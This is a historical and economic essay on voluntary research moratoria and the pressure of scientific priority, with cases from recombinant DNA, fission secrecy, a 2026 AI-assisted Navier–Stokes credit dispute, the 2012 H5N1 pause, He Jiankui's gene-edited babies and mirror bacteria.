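Colleagues had some means of noticing a breach of the halt, such as the requests for materials that reached Berg. In the summer of 1974 a commercial supplier sent enzymes to Singer's laboratory with a printed notice saying they were supplied on the understanding that nobody would use them for the suspended experiments. The notice shows how quickly the halt became known outside the original circle. It also shows that researchers could now buy enzymes from a company that had no way of checking how they were used.

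An experiment in 1973 gives more reason for doubt. John Morrow, another of Berg's graduate students, worked with Cohen and Boyer to put frog DNA into *E. coli*, and Berg did not learn of it until they had succeeded. Morrow broke no agreement, and he had picked frog DNA partly because it seemed less hazardous. But if Berg, at the centre of the field, could miss an important experiment by a member of his own laboratory and a colleague from down the hall, he could easily have missed a forbidden one on the other side of the country.

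After Lewis's encounter with Watson, the NIH began asking scientists who received Lewis's viruses to sign a memorandum accepting certain precautions. Fredrickson notes that a number of them did not follow it. If researchers broke a signed promise about particular samples, at least a few may have ignored a request in a journal.

On the other hand, a breach would have brought little. A researcher who wanted credit for a forbidden result had to either publish it, exposing the breach, or wait for the halt to end and gain a head start of a few months. Suppose, with the invented figures used earlier, that a researcher has twenty contacts worth 1 each and that the head start is worth 2. The researcher can then expect to lose by a breach if each contact has more than a 10 per cent chance of hearing of it and withdrawing. For a prize worth 10, that chance would have to exceed 50 per cent. The halt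 lasted only seven months, so even a low chance of discovery may have been enough to deter a breach.

### Funders, scope and the number of laboratories

Outside the United States, the halt was not entirely voluntary. The British Medical Research Council, which paid for much of the country's molecular biology, in effect banned the experiments named in the letter. The French government's research agency imposed similar limits that summer when it reviewed grants. These funders were responding to a request from American scientists, so the idea came from the network, but trust was not the only reason for a French biologist to comply.

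American scientists had no such ban to obey in 1974. But the signatories had asked the NIH for guidelines, so researchers could already see that their main funder would soon help set the rules. The day after Asilomar, a new NIH advisory committee adopted the conference statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. Panels of fellow scientists judged NIH grant applications, so a researcher who lost colleagues' respect might also lose funding. This makes it hard to separate the funder's power from the network's.

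The narrow scope of the halt also helped. The signatories suspended experiments that many people thought hazardous, but their letter left it to each scientist's judgement whether to put animal genes into bacteria, the work with the greatest commercial potential. In May 1974 *The New York Times* had reported on Morrow's experiment and the prospect that such bacteria could make insulin for people with diabetes.

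Few people could do the work, but the number was growing. Morrow's experiment had needed Cohen's plasmid and Boyer's enzyme, so Cohen and Boyer were well placed to know who was trying something similar. But Berg said the new method "made it possible for anybody to do anything", and the group at MIT expected it to attract many newcomers. A halt of several years would have had to restrain people who had never met the signatories and did not need their help.

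### The patent

Niels Reimers, who managed invention licensing at Stanford, read the newspaper article and saw a business opportunity. Cohen hesitated, but Reimers persuaded him that the university should not leave the profits to private companies. On 24 June 1974, two months after the meeting at MIT and a month before *Science* printed the letter, Cohen submitted a description of the invention to Reimers's office. Stanford applied for a patent in November, in the middle of the halt, naming Cohen and Boyer as inventors.

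The patent application rested on experiments that Cohen and Boyer had already published, so it did not break the halt. But it was awkward for people who were asking others to hold back. Morrow and Robert Helling, who had worked on those experiments, refused to sign statements that they were not co-inventors, and in January 1975 Morrow wrote to Berg about it. On 10 February Reimers reported on a discussion with Stanford biochemists about how other scientists would see a university that sought a patent while telling them to "go slow". Berg worried that publicity might derail the discussion of safety.

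Yi found that few researchers knew of the patent application before or during Asilomar. When Helling asked Cohen about it at the conference, Cohen refused to discuss it. Cohen had written that he would not gain personally from the patent, and nothing in Yi's account suggests that Berg hoped to profit. Still, some of the field's leaders kept quiet about a fact that could affect their colleagues' trust in the week when they most needed to trust one another. News of a breach of the halt could have stayed within a small group in the same way.

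The patent also meant that scientists were competing for money as well as credit. In its first decision, on 31 March 1975, the patent office accepted most of the claims to the process. A year later Boyer founded Genentech with an investor, Robert Swanson, and several laboratories were soon racing to clone the insulin gene.

### The San Francisco breach of 1977

One of those laboratories broke the NIH guidelines, which by then allowed researchers to use a new plasmid only after the NIH had certified it. Axel Ullrich, who worked in Howard Goodman's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, obtained the plasmid pBR322 from Boyer's laboratory. It had been approved but not yet certified, and Ullrich thought approval was enough. Between 16 January and 3 March he used it to clone rat insulin DNA.

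The laboratory discovered the mistake on 4 February. According to Yi, the scientists nevertheless kept working with the clones and showed that one contained insulin sequences. They later destroyed the clones. Their paper in *Science* described using a different plasmid, which the NIH had certified only three weeks before they completed the experiment, and some people suspected that the work had not happened as described. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists in the field were questioning how the group had worked so fast, since a team at Harvard was taking considerably longer over similar experiments.

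Word got out through an inaccurate rumour. A reporter telephoned Boyer to ask whether scientists at the university had accidentally created a bacterial virus that nobody could kill. The university investigated, and the admission became public in the autumn. Science News reported it in *Insulin Gene Researchers Admit Breach of Rules* (1 October 1977).

The penalties seem to have been light. The laboratory lost its clones, and the allegations raised doubts about whether it could patent its insulin work, but Yi mentions no colleague who cut ties with anyone involved. Opinion inside the laboratories may even have favoured carelessness, and the approval of colleagues a scientist sees every day can matter more than the disapproval of the wider field. An observer who spent about three months in Boyer's laboratory around this time wrote that among the young scientists racing for insulin "it seemed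 almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

This breach is only indirect evidence about the 1974 halt, because by 1977 there were federal rules, more competitors and a commercial race. It also counts against the view that funders keep order where networks fail, since the laboratory broke the NIH's own rules. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* examines other later cases of this kind: experiments that went ahead without a memorandum of agreement between Harvard and the NIH, and the use of recombinant DNA in patients with an inherited blood disease in Israel and Italy.

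The San Francisco case shows how long a breach could take to become public, even when rivals, journalists and a university were paying attention. Almost eight months passed between the laboratory's discovery of its mistake and the report in Science News. At that pace, a forbidden experiment done on the first day of the 1974 halt would have become public only after the halt was over.

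## Credit for being first as a pressure to publish

The San Francisco laboratory that broke the NIH rules in 1977 was racing several others to clone the insulin gene. Such races are common because scientists give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever reports it first. That credit makes up much of *G*, the gain from breaking an agreement to hold back.

### Why the first scientist gets the credit

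In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), the American sociologist Robert Merton gave the standard explanation of why scientists had quarrelled for centuries over who was first, as Newton and Leibniz did over the calculus. He argued that science as an institution prizes originality above almost everything else. Anyone may use a result once it is in print, so recognition is the only property its discoverer keeps. A scientist who denies a colleague that recognition breaks a rule that other scientists want to defend. Merton doubted that vanity caused the quarrels, because modest people and bystanders with nothing to gain also joined in.

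In *Toward a New Economics of Science*, Partha Dasgupta and Paul David (1994) gave economic reasons for rewarding only the first scientist to report a finding. Funders can't easily see how hard a scientist is working, so they do better to reward results, and a second report of the same finding adds little. Scientists must also disclose a finding to claim priority for it, so the rule encourages them to share knowledge. But a scientist may work for years and come second. Dasgupta and David thought that a salary for teaching, which doesn't depend on being first, helps scientists bear that risk.

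The philosopher Michael Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, defended the rule as a way of dividing scientists among projects. In a simplified example, two laboratories each have an even chance of making a discovery worth 100 to society. One laboratory alone brings an expected benefit of 50, and adding the second raises it to 75, so the second contributes 25. If every successful laboratory received a reward of 100, the second could expect 50, twice what it adds. If only the first to succeed is rewarded, and each is equally likely to be first, the second can expect 37.5. The priority rule still attracts too many people to the same problem, but fewer than a rule that rewards everyone who solves it.

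All these arguments depend on the assumption that society benefits from the discovery. When a result is dangerous, the first publication does most of the harm, and it also earns the most credit under the priority rule, whether or not the author knew of the danger.

### What a team loses by coming second

Suppose that a team already has a dangerous result and must decide whether to publish. Let *R* be the credit for being first, *s* the share of that credit the team would still get for coming second, and *r* the chance that a rival publishes while the team waits. Publishing at once brings *R*. Waiting brings *R* if no rival publishes and *s* × *R* if one does. The gain from publishing is the difference between the two:

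*G* = *r* × (1 − *s*) × *R*.

A team that trusts its rivals to wait therefore has little to gain from breaking the agreement. An experiment that nobody has done yet is different, because a laboratory that breaks the agreement gets a head start while its rivals comply. The French physicists of 1939, who feared being eclipsed if they waited, in effect thought that *r* was high and *s* was low.

The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein (2025) measured something close to *s* in *Scooped!*, a study of structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. These scientists deposit each structure in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which normally keeps it confidential until the paper appears. Hill and Stein looked for pairs of teams that had solved the same structure independently, where the second team deposited its structure before the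 first team's became public. Both teams had then finished most of the work without seeing the other's result, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of losing the race.

The scooped teams were 2.5 per cent less likely to publish, and 18 per cent less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals. Their papers received 20 per cent fewer citations than the winners' papers, or 44 per cent of the combined total. The effect on careers was modest. Hill and Stein also surveyed structural biologists, who expected being scooped to do more harm than it did.

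Their pessimism matters because people decide whether to publish based on what they expect. If *R* is 10 and a team thinks a rival has an even chance of publishing first, *G* is 1 if the team expects the loser to keep 80 per cent of the credit, but 5 if it expects the loser to get nothing. With twenty contacts worth 1 each, as in the earlier example, peers could deter the breach in the first case if each had more than a 5 per cent chance of hearing of it and withdrawing, but in the second case each would need more than a 25 per cent chance. Telling scientists what losers actually keep might therefore make restraint a little easier.

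Credit for coming second would probably help less with a discovery like fission. A second structure of the same protein is useful as a check on the first, but few people remember who came second to a famous result. The study also leaves out teams that gave up before depositing anything, so it may understate the loss from coming second.

In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein examined how the fear of losing the race to publish changes scientists' work on protein structures. They used what was known about each protein beforehand to estimate how much attention its structure was likely to attract, and counted the teams working on similar ones. They measured haste by the time between collecting the data and depositing the structure, and quality by technical scores such as image resolution and how well the model fits the data. The most promising structures drew the most competition, and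 scientists finished them faster and less well.

Part of the link between a structure's promise and its poor quality could be because important proteins are harder to work with. To check, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, which were paid to solve large numbers of structures and cared less about being first. The link was weaker among these groups, so at least some of the haste seems to come from the race to be first. A scientist who rushes to publish a result also has less time to notice that it is dangerous, although Hill and Stein did not study hazards.

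### Secrecy for advantage and secrecy for safety

Competition also leads scientists to withhold data, materials and information from one another. In *Data Withholding in Academic Genetics*, Eric Campbell and colleagues (2002) asked geneticists and other life scientists at the hundred American universities with the most NIH funding about requests for data, materials or further information on published research. Among geneticists who had made such requests, 47 per cent had been refused at least once in the previous three years, and 28 per cent of geneticists said that a refusal had left them unable to confirm published work. Only 12 per cent admitted to refusing anyone. Perhaps a few people refuse many requests, or scientists remember the refusals they receive better than the ones they give.

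The geneticists who admitted to withholding often did so for reasons unrelated to public danger. Eighty per cent said that producing what a colleague wanted would have taken too much effort, 64 per cent wanted to protect a student's or junior colleague's chance to publish, and 53 per cent wanted to protect their own.

Scientists can easily confuse secrecy that guards results from rivals with secrecy meant as restraint. In late January 1939 a secretary at Columbia University mistakenly opened a telegram from Hans Halban in Paris to the physicist George Placzek, and Leo Szilard learned its contents. As Szilard remembered it, the telegram read "Joliot's experiments secret". Weart explains that Szilard took this as the ordinary caution of a scientist who does not want rivals to profit from a hint. Szilard himself wanted secrecy as restraint. He concluded that Joliot was working on fission and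 wrote to him. He was right about fission, but Joliot had not begun those experiments when Placzek left Paris, and nobody knows what the telegram was about.

Secrecy to protect a lead and secrecy for safety differ in whom they exclude and when they end. A scientist protecting a lead hides it from close rivals and publishes when the paper is ready. Under Szilard's plan, close rivals in trusted countries would have seen everything, but nothing would have been made public until the danger had passed. In either case, an outsider sees only that nothing has been published. A competitor who had fallen behind might also ask others to keep quiet for safety's sake.

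The French had some reason to worry about losing credit. They learned from Weisskopf's telegram that the Columbia papers had already gone to the *Physical Review*, and they had yet to submit their estimate of the number of neutrons per fission. If everyone had stopped printing and used the dates when papers reached the journals to decide who was first, Columbia might have had the earlier claim to that number. Nothing in Weart's account suggests that Szilard intended this.

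### How Bohr protected Meitner and Frisch

A few weeks before Szilard's group asked for secrecy, Niels Bohr had worked hard to protect the priority of Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch. The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had found barium after bombarding uranium with neutrons. Meitner, Hahn's former collaborator, who had escaped from Berlin to Sweden, worked out with Frisch that the nucleus had split. Frisch explained this to Bohr in Copenhagen on 3 January 1939, four days before Bohr left for the United States (Stuewer, 1985, *Bringing the news of fission to America*). Bohr promised to say nothing there until he heard that Meitner and Frisch's note to *Nature* was in press.

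Bohr forgot to tell Léon Rosenfeld, a younger physicist who crossed the Atlantic with him, about the promise. On 16 January, the day they landed, Rosenfeld described the discovery to a physics club at Princeton. Isidor Rabi, who was in the audience, took the news back to Columbia. Frisch posted the note to *Nature* only that night, and he waited five more days before writing to Bohr. Bohr cabled him repeatedly and heard nothing.

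By 20 January Hahn and Strassmann's paper had reached Princeton, and Bohr saw that the news could not be kept quiet. He and Fermi presented it at a conference in Washington on 26 January. Columbia physicists had detected the fragments of split nuclei the day before, two more groups did so on 28 January, and Berkeley followed on the 31st. Bohr told everyone involved that "no public account of any such results could legitimately appear" without mentioning Meitner and Frisch. When he learned from a letter that Frisch had done the experiment himself, he telephoned Washington and New York and obtained a fair statement in a news agency's release of 30 January. He also held back his own theoretical note, asking Frisch to forward it only if Frisch and Meitner's note had already been submitted.

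Bohr only partly succeeded, since some newspapers still got the story wrong. But he told Frisch that the errors would not affect scientists' judgement, and Stuewer credits Bohr with protecting the pair's priority. Frisch had detected the fragments on 13 January, before any of the Americans, but his note on the experiment did not appear until 18 February.

Bohr kept his promise of silence, but the secret got out within days because one man did not know about the promise. His defence of Meitner and Frisch's credit was much more successful. Physicists already accepted that they should name the originators of an idea, so he only had to remind them. They also gave up very little, since they could still publish their own experiments as long as they mentioned Meitner and Frisch. Many of the same people took part in the attempt at secrecy that spring, but Szilard had to persuade physicists to accept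 a rule most of them had never heard of and to give up something they wanted.

### Ways to keep the credit while holding back

The people who organised restraint in publishing fission research knew that credit was an obstacle. When Eugene Wigner asked Paul Dirac for help in 1939, he warned that American scientists were willing to cooperate but realised they might lose out if scientists elsewhere published. By mid-1940, the organisers had proposed several ways to reduce this loss.

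| Device | What it offers the author | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Papers lodged with journals but not printed (1939) | A date that proves who was first | Editors who keep the text secret, and colleagues who accept its date |
| Extra pay for junior physicists (after the war began) | Income in place of early recognition | A funder who knows who is holding back |
| Later publication with the original date (1940) | Delayed credit, and praise for waiting | A committee that lasts long enough to keep its promise |

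The first device is meant to raise *s*, the share of credit a team keeps if someone else gets into print first. If everyone accepted the lodged date, *s* would be 1, and the team would lose no priority by waiting. But the team would still lack a published paper to show employers and funders, which was one of the French team's worries.

Szilard seems to have noticed the problem among younger men at Columbia. In a letter to the head of the government's uranium committee, quoted by Weart, he wrote that for a physicist without a reputation, not publishing was "a sacrifice which he should not be asked to make" without compensation. He suggested adding to the physicist's university salary, perhaps from a special fund. The committee did almost nothing about secrecy, so nobody found out whether the extra pay would have helped. The geneticists who withheld data to protect their students were also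 worried about early careers.

In 1940 Gregory Breit told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, in a book or some other form, with their original dates and "a suitable acknowledgment of the public spirit of the authors". The acknowledgement would have made restraint itself a source of reputation. Breit's committee also controlled what the American journals printed, so an author who waited was less likely to see an American rival publish first. The arrangement therefore both lowered *r* and raised *s*, which lodging papers with journals could not do alone.

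Rivals may fear that whoever keeps the register will alter a date or leak a manuscript. Robert Hooke used a partial remedy in 1676, when he published his law of springs as an anagram, which he explained two years later. The anagram established his date without revealing the law, so he did not have to trust anyone to keep it secret. A modern author can do the same by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a document. The string reveals practically nothing about the text, but anyone who later receives the document can recompute the string and check that it matches.

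Such a commitment proves only that a text existed on a certain day. A physicist in 1939 could have committed to four papers, each giving a different number of neutrons per fission, and later revealed the one that turned out to be right. To prevent this, colleagues would have to insist that authors reveal all their commitments. They would also have to agree to award credit by the date of commitment rather than the date of publication, and no technical device can make them do so.

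Szilard's extra pay is the fission proposal least vulnerable to distrust between rivals, because physicists who receive it are better off even if nobody honours the date on which their paper was lodged. But it requires a rich and trusted funder, and the pay would have to be large for an ambitious scientist. Breit's arrangement worked in one country in wartime, but it would have done little to reassure Joliot in 1939, because the American physicists on the committee would have been his competitors.

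### The quarrel over the Navier–Stokes problem

A dispute in September 2026 involved a fear similar to that of the French team, although nobody thought the result itself was dangerous. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving a Millennium Prize Problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The problem asks, in effect, whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working towards a solution with Levent Alpöge, an employee of the AI company Anthropic. Alpöge took part in a personal capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work*. The two used AI tools, including those of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, and proved a breakdown for the simpler Euler equations,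 which leave out viscosity.

Both sides agree that rumours set off what followed. In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company says it heard on 1 September that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and decided to try its newest internal model on all those still open. About 10,000 copies of the model, working together as agents, reached a proof for Navier–Stokes on 5 September, 88 hours after starting. OpenAI announced the proof on 8 September, hours after Buckmaster and Alpöge had released their own work.

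They disagree about what happened in between. OpenAI says it offered the pair a joint announcement recognising their priority because it believed they too had solved Navier–Stokes, then learned that they had solved the Euler problem with an external force. It acknowledges that they were first to do so. In a public statement, Buckmaster wrote that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, "twice asserted that he wanted Levent removed from authorship". He also described a remark by Bubeck about his career as a threat.

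Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". In a longer reply, reported in TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, he said he had never asked to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work. He said they had been discussing whether Buckmaster might lead a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and that he thought it would be inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He apologised for his remark about Buckmaster's career, calling it an "extremely poor choice of words". The conversations were private, and TNW notes that neither account has been independently tested.

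The mathematicians also dispute where the ideas came from. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Buckmaster said he believed OpenAI had been tipped off about the pair's approach, and pointed to circumstantial evidence. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. It also says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa also have a claim to credit because, according to Scientific American, they originally developed the approach used to solve the problem.

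A register of dated papers would have settled little of this. Buckmaster and Alpöge could have lodged their drafts to show what they knew before 1 September, but OpenAI already accepts that they were first with their Euler result. The drafts could not show whether a model had learned anything from the pair's sessions with OpenAI's tools. TNW points out that people would need to know which products the pair had used, whether OpenAI could train on the data, and what the agents' logs contain. The offer of credit did not reassure Buckmaster either, and he turned it down. It came from the competitor that held the other proof, and no neutral body was involved.

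The speed of the response is more worrying for restraint. In 1939 American physicists needed only days to confirm fission once they knew what to look for, but they were repeating a fairly simple experiment. Here a mistaken rumour about what had been solved led a company to attempt a famous open problem and produce a proof within a week. A group that withholds a dangerous result may therefore have to hide that the result exists. Otherwise *r*, the chance that a rival reaches the result while the group waits, could be close to 1 in fields where such models work well. Mathematics is probably an extreme case, because agents can check a proof without a laboratory. Buckmaster and his colleagues were also already close to an answer, so the problem was ready to be solved.

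Haste affected quality much as it did in structural biology. Buckmaster told NPR that OpenAI's rush had forced him to publish papers he was not happy with, and several mathematicians found OpenAI's 166-page manuscript almost unreadable. They mostly accept that it is correct because OpenAI supplied a version in Lean, a programming language used to check proofs. On 11 September, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a letter of protest. El Espectador's *La carta con la que reconocidos matemáticos advierten sobre los riesgos* reports their complaint that hurried announcements leave no time to write up results properly or cite earlier work, which could cause serious problems of attribution and plagiarism.

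Some mathematicians wanted to go further and impose informal sanctions. At a meeting in Heidelberg on 15 September, Michael Harris of Columbia University said that people who act destructively towards the community "should not be considered members of good standing". Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* reports that another panellist, Geordie Williamson, agreed. A third, the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, had joined OpenAI in July and thought the complaints were overshadowing the achievement. Martin Hairer, who signed the letter of protest, agreed ten days later to sit on a mathematics advisory group for OpenAI. He may do more good there than he would by refusing, but OpenAI has not lost much standing among leading mathematicians if it can still recruit them.

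OpenAI set up the group to help it review and share new results. In its announcement, which NPR quotes, the company wrote that the group would not advise it on how fast to pursue mathematics internally. The members may improve how OpenAI gives credit, but they have no formal say in whether it competes to be first to the next result. In early October, NDTV's *OpenAI's 377 Math Findings 'Destroyed Careers Of Young Mathematicians'* reported that Buckmaster still uses AI tools but no longer gives them ideas he considers original.

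## Three later tests: bird flu, gene-edited babies and mirror bacteria

The claim about networks was based on fission and recombinant DNA, so those two cases are a poor test of it. Biologists have since faced comparable decisions over a bird flu virus, gene-edited children, and mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet build.

### The bird flu pause of 2012

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that seldom infects people and does not pass easily between them, but it kills many of those it does infect. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Madison, Wisconsin, submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* on versions they had made that could spread between ferrets. Flu researchers use ferrets as stand-ins for humans.

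According to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012), the US government, on the advice of its biosecurity board, asked both journals on 20 December to print only the main conclusions and leave out details that would let others repeat the work. A month later, 39 influenza researchers from around the world announced in the same journals that they would pause such experiments for 60 days (Asian Scientist, *Controversial H5N1 Avian Flu Research Put On Hold For 60 Days*, 2012). They would stop making dangerous H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals and stop experiments with the viruses that already spread between ferrets (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Flu researchers pause for thought*, 2012). Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, could name only one American precedent in biomedical research, the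 halt on recombinant DNA.

Government pressure explains much of the pause. Fouchier said that he, Kawaoka and Adolfo García-Sastre of New York had started the letter, and acknowledged that they were worried about a government move to stop the research. "It's a pity that it has come to this," he said in an interview quoted in CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*. Both teams had finished their experiments and submitted their papers before officials intervened, and neither seems to have planned a pause until then. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had sponsored both studies, so even Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam had reason to consider the US government's position.

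Officials also influenced how long the pause lasted, which was a year rather than the planned 60 days. In October 2012 Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that the pause was originally meant to give them time to explain the benefits of the work and their safety measures. They had then extended it while authorities reviewed the conditions for such research. A Dutch commission considered the Rotterdam laboratory's existing precautions adequate, but Canada's public health agency required the highest level of containment. The three proposed that anyone with approval from their government and institution should resume. In January 2013 they declared the pause over in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, saying its aims had been met in some countries and nearly met in others.

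Still, nobody had ordered the scientists to stop, and an American agency could have stopped only the researchers it funded. Three well-connected researchers gathered signatures from many countries within a month of the government's request. As with the fission papers in 1940, scientists acted because of outside pressure and organised through personal ties.

The five conditions held unevenly. Acquaintance and authority were strong because the people leading the work signed, although the 39 signatories may not all have known one another. Breaches would have been fairly visible, because ferret experiments with such a virus need a containment laboratory and usually a permit. The threat of sanctions came mainly from governments. The two leading teams had little to gain from a breach, because they already had their main results and would get the credit for them.

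The flu pause lacked agreement on the danger of the research. The scientists who signed the DNA letter in 1974 wanted to know whether the hazard was real. The organisers of the flu pause thought the research essential for preparing for a pandemic, and argued that its benefits outweighed the risks because nature might produce a transmissible virus anyway. They did agree that they were in danger of losing control of their field. That was enough for a pause, but it gave them no reason to prolong it once officials were satisfied.

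The American government has since taken over much of the decision. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bars federal money for experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, including greater transmissibility, if the result could seriously harm society. The policy replaces frameworks from 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, according to *HHS to stop funding 'dangerous' life sciences research* in Becker's Hospital Review. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals fall under the ban, and each year a review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that say they do not. Anyone who fails to recognise and report forbidden work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The pause of 2012 relied largely on the state to make research visible and to punish violations, and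 these rules now provide for both. The policy only encourages institutions that take no federal money to follow similar procedures.

### He Jiankui's circle of trust

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. He had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable a gene for a protein that HIV uses to infect immune cells. The girls' father had HIV, but an ordinary laboratory procedure prevented him from passing it on. Edited children can pass the changes to their descendants, and most scientists thought it far too early to try such editing.

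Ryan Ferrell, who handled He Jiankui's publicity, listed five dozen people who had no part in He's study but knew or suspected what was happening before it became public. Ferrell called them the circle of trust. The journalist Jon Cohen (2019) reported this in *Science*, in *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'*.

| Confidant | Tie to He Jiankui | What the confidant learned | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
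| Michael Deem, Rice University | Doctoral adviser | Attended a meeting in June 2017 at which couples discussed consent | Later said the participants understood the risks |
| Yu Jun, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Adviser to his company | Attended the same meeting | Says he did not know of a plan to implant edited embryos |
| Stephen Quake, Stanford | Postdoctoral supervisor | The plan early on, and the pregnancy in April 2018 | Discouraged it, then urged him to get proper approval |
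| Bill Efcavitch, biotechnology executive | Adviser to his company | The plan early on, and the pregnancy in April 2018 | Asked why he would risk his career |
| Craig Mello, Nobel laureate | Adviser to his company | The pregnancy | Objected, and asked not to hear more |
| Steve Lombardi, consultant | Helped him look for investors | The plan in August 2017 | Warned him about ethics, but approached investors for a related company |
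| William Hurlbut, Stanford | Gave him ethical advice | That he wanted to do it | Tried to dissuade him |
| Matthew Porteus, Stanford | Attended a small meeting with him in 2017 | In January 2018, that an ethics panel had approved the plan | Argued against it at length |
| Pei Duanqing, stem cell scientist | Attended the same small meeting | The implanted embryos, according to two unnamed sources | Criticised it strongly, according to the same sources |

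Cohen mentions no confidant who alerted the authorities or the press. The secret came out because the reporter Antonio Regalado found a description of the trial in a Chinese registry. If each of sixty people had independently had a 2 per cent chance of speaking out, there would have been about a 70 per cent chance that at least one did. Either each person was very unlikely to speak out, or each left it to someone else.

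Their reasons varied. Porteus assumed he had talked He Jiankui out of the experiment. Hurlbut believed a friendly relationship "might preempt foolish behavior". Efcavitch, who is not a doctor, doubted that any pregnancy would survive and secretly hoped the experiment would fail. Yu said that he had been chatting with Deem about something else and that what happened in the room was "not my business". Quake said he certainly did not approve of the experiment, though on hearing of the pregnancy he had written, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* (Kofler, 2019) reports that scholars who admitted to knowing described unease and uncertainty about He Jiankui's intentions. Hurlbut summed up by saying that people "weren't clear what to do".

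These explanations are more convincing for people who heard only of a plan. Those who learned of the pregnancy in April could no longer doubt He Jiankui's intentions, and they had about seven months to speak out. It was too late to prevent the first pregnancy, but speaking out might have prevented a second, which he disclosed in November.

People did disapprove, but only in private conversations. Jennifer Doudna, a pioneer of CRISPR, had organised the small meeting in 2017 with Hurlbut, and was helping to organise an international summit on gene editing with Pei. She learned about the babies only in the week of the summit. So there were links through which someone could have warned a leading figure, but nobody used them. This fits Burt's objection that people in closed networks keep awkward opinions to themselves. Several confidants also had a connection to He Jiankui's company, and former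 supervisors had their own reputations to consider. A year later, MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019) noted that American researchers and universities had given incomplete or equivocal accounts of their involvement. Stanford cleared Quake, Hurlbut and Porteus without publishing the details of its review.

Personal ties can therefore protect a violator. They brought He Jiankui advice, introductions and some credibility by association, and gave his advisers a reason to handle the matter privately. A private objection had been enough in 1971, when Robert Pollack telephoned Paul Berg, but Berg had not yet done the experiment and was willing to ask others. A colleague who relies on persuasion has to trust the other person to say how far the work has gone, and when Porteus objected, He Jiankui did not tell him that he had already tried to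 transfer an edited embryo.

After the news broke, He Jiankui lost his university post and the leadership of his company, and more than a hundred Chinese scientists signed a statement calling the research "crazy". The state sentenced him to three years in prison, as CBS News reported in a story listed by the Science History Institute. But he does not seem to have expected such a response, so the risk of it probably did little to deter him. His application for ethical approval had compared the experiment to the work on in vitro fertilisation that won a Nobel Prize, and Doudna recalled that he seemed surprised by the criticism.

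There was also no simple rule for He Jiankui to break. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies had concluded that trials of such editing "might be permitted" under strict criteria. He told one of the committee's members, the bioethicist Alta Charo, that he had met them all. The historian Benjamin Hurlbut, William's son, blames the committee for not drawing a clearer line. Charo doubts that a moratorium would have stopped He, and she may be right. But a clear prohibition might have changed what his confidants did, because they would have known that he was breaking a rule and not just making a dubious judgement.

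### The appeal against mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from "right-handed" units and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule. It could not evolve from existing life, because all of these molecules would have to reverse at once, so it could arise only if someone built it.

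Scientists had warned in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life, but funders still considered them an interesting challenge. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a group that wanted to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells. Chinese and European funders had supported related projects. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, told Zimmer (2024) of *The New York Times* that the idea was "inherently incredibly cool".

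Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies the risks of biotechnology, became worried about mirror cells as they began to look feasible. He took the matter to biosecurity experts at Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned with threats to humanity. As with recombinant DNA, someone who was not doing the research helped raise the alarm.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). They reasoned that many bacteria, including *E. coli*, can live on nutrients that have no handedness, so their mirror versions could find food in nature. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and would probably miss many mirror molecules. The viruses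 that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might not be able to eat them. Researchers could make mirror bacteria dependent on an artificial nutrient, but others could remove that dependence fairly easily. Drugs and resistant crops could protect only a fraction of what was at risk.

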